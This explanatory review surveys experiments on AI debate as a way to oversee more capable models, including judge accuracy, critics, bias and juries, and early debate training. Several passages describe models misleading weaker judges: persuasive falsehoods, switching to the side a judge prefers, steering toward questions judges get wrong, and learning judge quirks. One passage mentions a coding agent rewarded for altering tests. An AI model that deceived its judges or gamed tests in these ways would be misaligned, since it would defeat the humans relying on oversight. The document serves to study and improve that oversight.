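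In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two models that could see an image debated a question about it before a judge that could process only text. The judge had each debater's description of the image but could not check it. The debaters debated only questions on which they disagreed, and each defended its own answer.

Debate still helped the judge. The weakest of the four models answered 30.7% of the disputed questions correctly by itself. The judge was right 46.5% of the time when that model was the consultant and 59.3% when it debated the others. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%, so debate added almost nothing to consultancy. In many cases, consultants persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, and debaters did so less.

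This shows that an opponent can be useful even when the judge can't verify anything, but the conditions were favourable. No debater had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate lying. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with an invented description. The judge was also a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as each debater, so it may have solved some questions by itself once it had two descriptions to compare.

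On many important questions, debaters have nothing equivalent to a quotation to show the judge. Even in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, 26% of the mistaken verdicts involved a correct answer that was hard to support with quotations. They suggest using simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics, but note that a strong model may also have knowledge that it can't cite and that no tool can easily check. Michael and colleagues raise the same concern about expert intuition, which was hard to show a judge in the physics debates.

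## Experiments in which the judge is less able than the debaters

In the experiments with stories, a debater could often settle a question by quoting a sentence the judge had not seen. When the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less able, they can only point out something the judge has overlooked or explain a step the judge couldn't have worked out alone. The judge still has to follow the explanation, as people supervising a more capable AI system would.

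Debate can also do more damage in this design, because a judge who can see the problem may already be right most of the time, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer can mislead them. A judge who hasn't read the story has less accuracy to lose, since they are right only about half the time without help. Comparing debate with direct answering is therefore more important here.

### Nine tasks and four judges

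Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad study of capability gaps in 2024. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks, each question with one right and one wrong answer. On three tasks, the judge could not see the article that the debaters were quoting. The other six, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, very hard science questions, and college-level questions about images. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, all far behind current models.

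Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did less well against direct answering. The table shows the results for the five text-only tasks on which the judge saw everything.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
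| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 a little or not at all. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so the image questions did not test debate with a judge weaker than the debaters.

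Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues infer that a weak model makes better use of information it reads directly than of information it gets through a debate.

The researchers suspect that training is part of the problem, because models are trained to answer questions and are less used to judging debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own weaker reasoning and disregarded the debaters'. If the researchers are right about training, then training the judges might help more than improving the debaters.

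Later work also suggests that the results of debate depend on the judge. The forum post *inference only debate experiments using math problems* reports similar results on 100 school mathematics questions. In debates about common misconceptions, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' success rate stayed flat, as expected when they compete against each other. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

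### Letting the debaters choose a side

A model in actual use would normally give the answer it considers best, so Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when models choose their side. They reused existing conversations. For open consultancy, they selected the consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it gave when asked directly. In open debate, one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other had to oppose it.

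In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right answer. In open debate, they did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much better when it had chosen wrongly. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but it was higher in open consultancy when the judge couldn't see the article.

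If the judge's verdicts were used as training rewards, open debate would be better than open consultancy, even where the two are equally accurate, because it would reward the model's mistakes less often. Open consultancy would reward mistakes about as much as correct answers, so training would reinforce both.

### Scoring the reward for honesty

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of oversight. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to argue. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

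Instead, they measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Suppose a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second:

log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29

A judge who believes everything gives both models a probability of 1, so the difference is zero and honesty earns nothing extra.

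The same example shows how accuracy can mislead. If the model lies half the time, the judge gives the right answer an average probability of 60%. If the model lies only a tenth of the time, the average rises to 76%, although the judge is just as easy to fool and the agent score difference is unchanged. In a debate where copies of one model speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same exchange whichever copy is honest, so the agent score difference effectively measures accuracy. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly when comparing debate with other methods.

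Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the stronger models had a calculator that the judge lacked. To avoid infinite values, they used a version of the score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on the format. Direct answering scored 1.24, assuming that a model earns reward for agreeing with what the judge already thinks. A single argument from one side scored 1.23, and consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37.

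Debate did only slightly better than direct answering, and it beat consultancy mostly because consultancy did so badly. Sudhir and colleagues think the judge became easier to manipulate when it could question the consultant. The models' instructions also differed between methods, which may have contributed.

The agent score difference has its own limits. Researchers have to tell a model to lie, and it may not lie the way a model with its own reasons for deceiving the judge would. The score is also an average, but Sudhir and colleagues note that a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could cause a disaster.

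### A critic who may agree

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported mostly negative results for debates in which the models wrote their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. The worst results came from programming tasks on which both debaters were wrong, where judges gave the right verdict 11% of the time in debates and 62% in consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako thought that two confident opponents made judges think one of them had to be right.

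They later attributed much of this failure to faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave ten, the judge approved, and the experiment recorded a mistake. Faulty tests can't explain all 11 losses, though, because at least three came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with exact solutions.

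In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried again with better tests and a different format (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In two shorter versions without speeches, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with one critique.

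The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The debaters were better at the tasks than the judges in every pairing. The gap was largest for two Google models on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In June, the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

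The table gives macro-F1 scores for each debater and judge. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
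| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

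On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Those three gains are the clearest so far in experiments where the judge could see everything. Extra computation does not explain the gain on code, because showing the judge two independent consultants did not close the gap.

Comparing debate only with consultancy overstates its benefit in mathematics, because judges did worse with the proposers' speeches defending their own solutions than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by about five points, made almost no difference to gpt-oss and lowered the smallest judge's score by five points.

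Most of the improvement on code and puzzles came from identifying wrong solutions. After reading one critique, the larger Qwen judge was 35 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution than when it saw only the solution, and the Gemini judge was about 20 points less likely. Without a critique, Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct solutions. The critic made it 33 points more likely to approve a correct solution, but also 8.5 points more likely to approve a wrong one.

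A reader of the June post objected that macro-F1 penalises judges who nearly always approve, as judges tend to do in consultancy, and so might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. By that measure, in the three pairings that had gained on code and puzzles, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points but remained statistically significant.

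### What a useful critic needs

Elasky and colleagues found that in all three successful pairings on code and puzzles, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These two conditions did not hold in the other two pairings.

The larger model in a pairing doesn't automatically meet the first condition. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the unsuccessful pairings the critic had nothing to add because it was no better at checking than the judge.

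For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have skipped this work because it had the critic's opinion.

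The experiment can't show whether each condition matters separately, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. When the larger Qwen model judged the code debates instead of the smaller one, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one, and the latter was no longer statistically significant. Debate scored 83 to 85 in all four cases, while consultancy improved. The original instructions were for judges to be suspicious of the proposer and build their own checks, which led the smaller judge to reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that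 made consultancy perform poorly.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The June post accepts that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite being told to check. That description seems too harsh. By one measure, the larger Qwen judge was right 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 46.6% of the time when the critic was wrong. A judge that only copied the critic would have scored 100% and 0%. But the judge still depended heavily on the critic and would probably do worse with one trying to mislead it.

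The experiment didn't include such a critic. The reader who questioned macro-F1 had worked on earlier adversarial debates, and also objected that the format was "a scaffolded grader" rather than debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Because the critic may agree, the format is closer to the cooperative disagreement resolution of Jiang and colleagues than to a zero-sum game. The results are good evidence that an able critic with no reason to lie can help a weaker judge, but little evidence that competition would make a critic honest.

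A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge found the actual error. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that most studies of debate don't check for this. In a pilot debate about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution without testing the claim it depended on. The final answer happened to be correct, so the approval counted as a success.

### Rebuttals that changed nothing

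In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, judges who read a single critique reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who read the full debate, and the rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and Sudhir and colleagues found none between two turns and four.

This is awkward for debate, because in theory its power comes from long exchanges. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their problems may have been too simple, since in theory extra rounds help only with harder ones. Another likely reason is that the rules did not require the debaters to narrow their disagreement. In the prime game, each round halves the range in dispute until the judge has a single number to check. In these experiments, a second speech could repeat the first or raise a new point, and the judge still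 had to evaluate the whole solution.

The debaters had also never been trained to win debates, so they may not have known how to use a second round. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to judging finished answers and leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training. For only labelling a solution as right or wrong, their results favour asking for one critique, which takes less computation.

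### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Kenton and colleagues also tested the truth advantage directly, by having five debaters of different strengths argue both sides and rating how persuasive they were on each. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more skilled, and the judge was hardly more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues' more encouraging trend may therefore depend partly on the quotations that skilled debaters can find.

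In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave the false side an advantage. One copy of a model explained the right answer in a neutral tone, and another defended a common misconception forcefully and without admitting any doubt. A third copy chose between the answers and rated its confidence. One question was which Spanish football club with a white and black kit helped found the national league and has a name beginning with "Real". The right answer was Real Union, and the persuasive copy argued for Real Madrid.

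Agarwal and Khanna tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and all of them sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. The models were generally least likely to make confident mistakes when each side wrote about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers left out useful detail and longer ones gave more room for rhetoric.

These results don't refute the truth advantage, which concerns two equally able debaters who are both trying to win. In this experiment, only one side was trying to persuade, and the other could not reply. The same model played every part, so there was also no capability gap. The danger applies more to a system that reads conflicting web pages than to a debate.

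*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem with most of these tests. A debater assigned a wrong answer may believe it is right, in which case it isn't lying. An experiment about right and wrong answers therefore doesn't show whether lying is difficult.

In one experiment, researchers asked four models for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They repeated and reworded the questions and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

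This supports the claim that lying is harder, but another result seems to contradict it. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing what that model believed, it rated the arguments that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI.

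Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge would be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely did so when given no description. Letting debaters choose their side therefore doesn't guarantee that they will defend what they believe.

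The judge's own opinions may explain much of the persuasive advantage. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different models arguing each side, and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's existing views strongly influenced the verdicts. If models share many moral views, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's too. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't separate an advantage for sincerity from an advantage for agreeing with the judge.

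## Judges who already hold a view or share a bias

The models that debated moral dilemmas often switched to the side their judge was likely to prefer. A debater with an assigned side can similarly choose arguments that fit what the judge already thinks. This does little harm when the judge's beliefs are right. When they are wrong, the honest debater is at a disadvantage, because the opponent can appeal to beliefs that the honest debater has to change.

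A true general belief can also mislead a judge. For example, a judge who rightly thinks that masks help against COVID-19 may be reluctant to accept that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on judges with known beliefs. They selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650 people in the United States. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then took part in either a three-round debate or a consultancy. GPT-4o played the debaters or the consultant. It could cite sources, and the judge could question it.

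The table shows how often judges were right before and after the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges only because consultants made them less accurate. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference in advantage between the two groups (p = 0.13).

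Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer surprisingly often, about 60% of the time, when a consultant argued against it. Sceptics did so 39% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who was right and 37% after hearing one who was wrong. As in the debates about stories, judges did better after a debate than after hearing only a consultant who was wrong, but worse than after hearing only one who was right.

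Debate was better at preserving correct beliefs than at correcting false ones. Judges who started out right and very confident ended up wrong in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies. Those who started out wrong and very confident changed to the right answer in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be chance. Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

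The experiment is a weaker test of prejudice than it appears, because the sceptics' general views hardly affected their answers to these specific claims. They began with an accuracy of about 61%, compared with 64% for the mainstream group. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges whose beliefs strongly favour the wrong answer.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the human participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about vaccines. These judges were right after 77.3% of debates, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers suggest that such judges could supervise advanced models. But in debates, the judges with personas agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than the judge without one (67.9%), so closer imitation of people doesn't explain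 their higher accuracy. GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so there was no capability gap between the two. A further test, on claims about climate change, used only AI judges.

Accuracy did not fall when the debaters knew the judge's persona and so had a chance to exploit it. This is mildly reassuring, but the debaters were not trained to win. They relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories, and training on a judge's verdicts could change that.

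### False beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which a false general belief leads to false specific ones. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half of the human judges in each condition started with the true general belief and the rest with the false one.

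The study had 507 participants in five conditions. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The consultant was also Claude Opus 4.5.

Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate also changed far more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

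The debate group's gain partly reflects its low starting point. Before reading anything, the group was about ten points less accurate than the consultancy group. Afterwards it was nine points more accurate, but that difference could easily be chance, since the percentages are based on only 92 and 80 people. Two other groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Accuracy rose in all three groups, which supports the claim that debate helps, but the true gain may be well below 16 points.

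In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done better on the second statement too. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for judgements made before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

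### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI judges evaluated the same debates, first with their own knowledge and then with an instruction to hold a true or false belief about the subject. The table gives their accuracy before and after a debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief, true for half the judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
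| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models also lost accuracy when they had no assigned belief. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Average accuracy near 50% hides changes in opposite directions. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%.

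Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the model judges without assigned beliefs had little to learn. The human judges knew much less about the subjects, so they were in a similar position to the judges who hadn't read the story, even though the experiment did not hide any text from them.

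The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. This would explain why the small models did badly. It fits less well with the human results, because people benefited most from debate even though the researchers presume the gap between judge and debaters was largest for them.

Assigned beliefs are also a poor imitation of real ones. The models were instructed to answer authentically from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its assigned view may have given more weight to the first half of the instruction.

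### Believing the model because it is usually right

Judges may also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. People who know that a model is usually right have a reason to accept its answers without checking them. The consultants in the previous experiments were wrong about half the time, so those experiments couldn't measure this effect.

*Confirmation bias* begins with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, however, longer conversations went with worse answers, which casts doubt on the result as evidence that people can spot a model's mistakes through conversation. People exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

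This pattern could arise if people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a person knows one answer in five for certain. If the model does no better on those questions than on the rest, the pair will be right 80% of the time without the person finding any flaw in the model's reasoning. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.2 percentage points. This explanation doesn't cover the second task in the 2022 experiment, which asked questions about long stories, because nobody had time to learn the answers and longer conversations made no difference.

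The study then tested two simple forms of help on questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5, and half first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Neither group did better than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. They also made people less inclined to move toward the model's answer, which helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right. Unlike in the COVID-19 debates, people's confidence was less realistic after reading both arguments,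 with a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 without them (lower is better).

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help with the checking. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half.

The online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant who couldn't follow the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". GPT-4's research questions were not good enough to prevent this. For its wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

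### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs. Its last two columns describe the two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban.

| | COVID-19 claims | Unfamiliar science | Arguments for both answers | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 507, in five conditions | 192 | 106 |
| Judgements per person | About 9 debates and 7 consultancies | 1 | 4 | 48 |
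| Accuracy of always trusting a single adviser | About 50% | About 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with the method tested | 70% | 58% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy in the comparison group | 60% | 49% | 69% | 74% |

The difference in the consultant's reliability probably matters most. When a consultant is wrong half the time, trusting it is a bad strategy, and anything that makes judges less trusting can help. When it is right 75% of the time, a method has to identify its errors without making judges reject too many correct answers. *Confirmation bias* notes that its researchers knew of no published experiment that had shown an advantage over open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

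The debate formats also differed. In the first two studies, debaters replied to each other over three rounds. The closest equivalent in the third study was a pair of opposing arguments with no replies. Its results therefore don't contradict the finding that debate can help, and it contains no claim about longer debates. Rebuttals might explain the different results, although they added little in the earlier experiments on stories and computer code.

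The participants in both studies were online workers. The COVID-19 study collected many judgements from only 68 people, whose views it had surveyed carefully, so its averages depend heavily on those individuals. The 2026 study had far more participants, but their beliefs about obscure technologies were often closer to guesses than convictions, so its finding that debate corrects false beliefs may not extend to beliefs that people care about.

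### Errors that every judge makes

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Taking a majority vote among more people, or among copies of one model, reduces random mistakes but not systematic errors, which most of the voters make on the same questions.

A judge's low error rate gives little protection against a debater who can influence which question the judge answers. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. If training teaches debaters to end half of their debates on questions that people get wrong, the judge will be wrong in half of all debates. The debaters could learn to do this just by repeating whatever had won before, without understanding the bias.

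UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for cases where people make few errors but nobody knows which answers are wrong. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Before the debate, Bob commits to a way of picking out at most 1% of questions. If one of those questions comes up, he can replace the human answer with any other. Alice should therefore win only if her argument would survive errors on any 1% of questions. An argument that relies on one unusual kind of judgement will fail, but one with many different kinds of support may survive.

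Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question, so a saved copy of him decides as questions arise, as in cross-examination. Checking the copy on a random sample shows whether it rejects more than 1%.

The rule depends on how the 1% is measured. If it means 1% of the questions people normally answer, trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask would avoid this problem, but we would then need to assume that people are mostly right about those questions too.

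A reader of the post objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be allowed to overrule every judgement that matters and defeat true claims as well as false ones. The reader also asked how anyone could know the error rate without correct answers to compare with. One reply was to have expert teams spend much longer on a sample of questions. Another was to raise the assumed error rate until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which would make the rule practical but wouldn't show that it was safe.

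### Juries

Another response is to use several judges who are unlikely to share the same errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, asks whether supervision would improve if judgements were weighted by confidence, several people's ratings were pooled, or people talked before deciding. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tested several of these ideas.

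For human judges, voting worked best. The researchers grouped the verdicts they had already collected and counted the votes. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighting made only two more groups right after a debate.

Most of this gain follows from the arithmetic of voting. Individual accuracy in the same data rose from about 47% to 61%. A majority of three independent judges with those accuracies would be right about 46% of the time at first and 66% afterwards. Voting moves accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already leans, so it can increase the benefit of a good debate but also makes a shared bias more decisive.

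Discussing the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked in small groups, and rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after one person talked to two AI models.

In the AI panels, discussion sometimes led judges to abandon correct views. The researchers formed panels of three or seven judges, assigning true beliefs to a bare majority in half of the panels and false beliefs to a bare majority in the other half. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone incorrect judge. In panels of seven, correct judges in the minority gave in 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for incorrect ones. The correct judges gave in more often even though they had started out more confident.

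Carro and colleagues say this may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also mention another explanation, that models stick more firmly to a false belief when instructed to hold one. The difference was not statistically significant in the test that accounted for confidence (p = 0.22). The evidence of pressure to conform is much clearer. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answers, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed theirs, and the panels' overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

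Panels that mixed five models did better. Mistaken minorities now gave way to the majority more often than correct ones did, both in panels of three (25.8% versus 18.7%) and in panels of seven (27.8% versus 11.1%). Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while uniform panels gained nothing from having seven members instead of three. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personas made the difference.

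Diversity among judges makes shared errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose each of three judges is reliably wrong about 10% of questions. If their blind spots are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong about only 2.8% of questions. That is a large improvement for ordinary questions, but a debater that learned to steer towards the questions most of the judges get wrong could still win on those every time. In the panel experiments, the researchers assigned the statements that debaters defended, so the debaters had no opportunity to look for such questions.

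## Training models by debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning debates, but in most experiments so far, researchers have only prompted already trained models to debate. A prompted model argues in ways it already knows, while training tries out many ways of arguing and reinforces the ones the judge rewards. Training could teach a model to find and explain real errors, but it could also teach it to exploit weaknesses in the judge that no prompted debate would reveal. Elasky and colleagues, for example, showed that an able critic can help a weak judge produce better reward labels, but they didn't train a model on those labels, so their critic couldn't have learned to exploit the judge.

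Training also changes the measure of success. Earlier experiments mostly tested whether the judge picked the right answer. Debate training succeeds if the proposer's first answer is right more often, since users would see only that answer.

In a post about their 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues explain why developers might need such a method. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code is easy to maintain. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for people to grade quickly. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to grade the next generation, while people design the rules of the debates and audit the results. They also worry about what models learn from grading mistakes. For example, a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it is supposed to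 pass may learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

### Early training on stories

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. A version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the debates that followed from each, and training made the model more likely to produce the more successful speech.

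The trained debater beat an earlier version of itself 82.5% of the time, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The debater had learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with an untrained one (correlation 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests consultants had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

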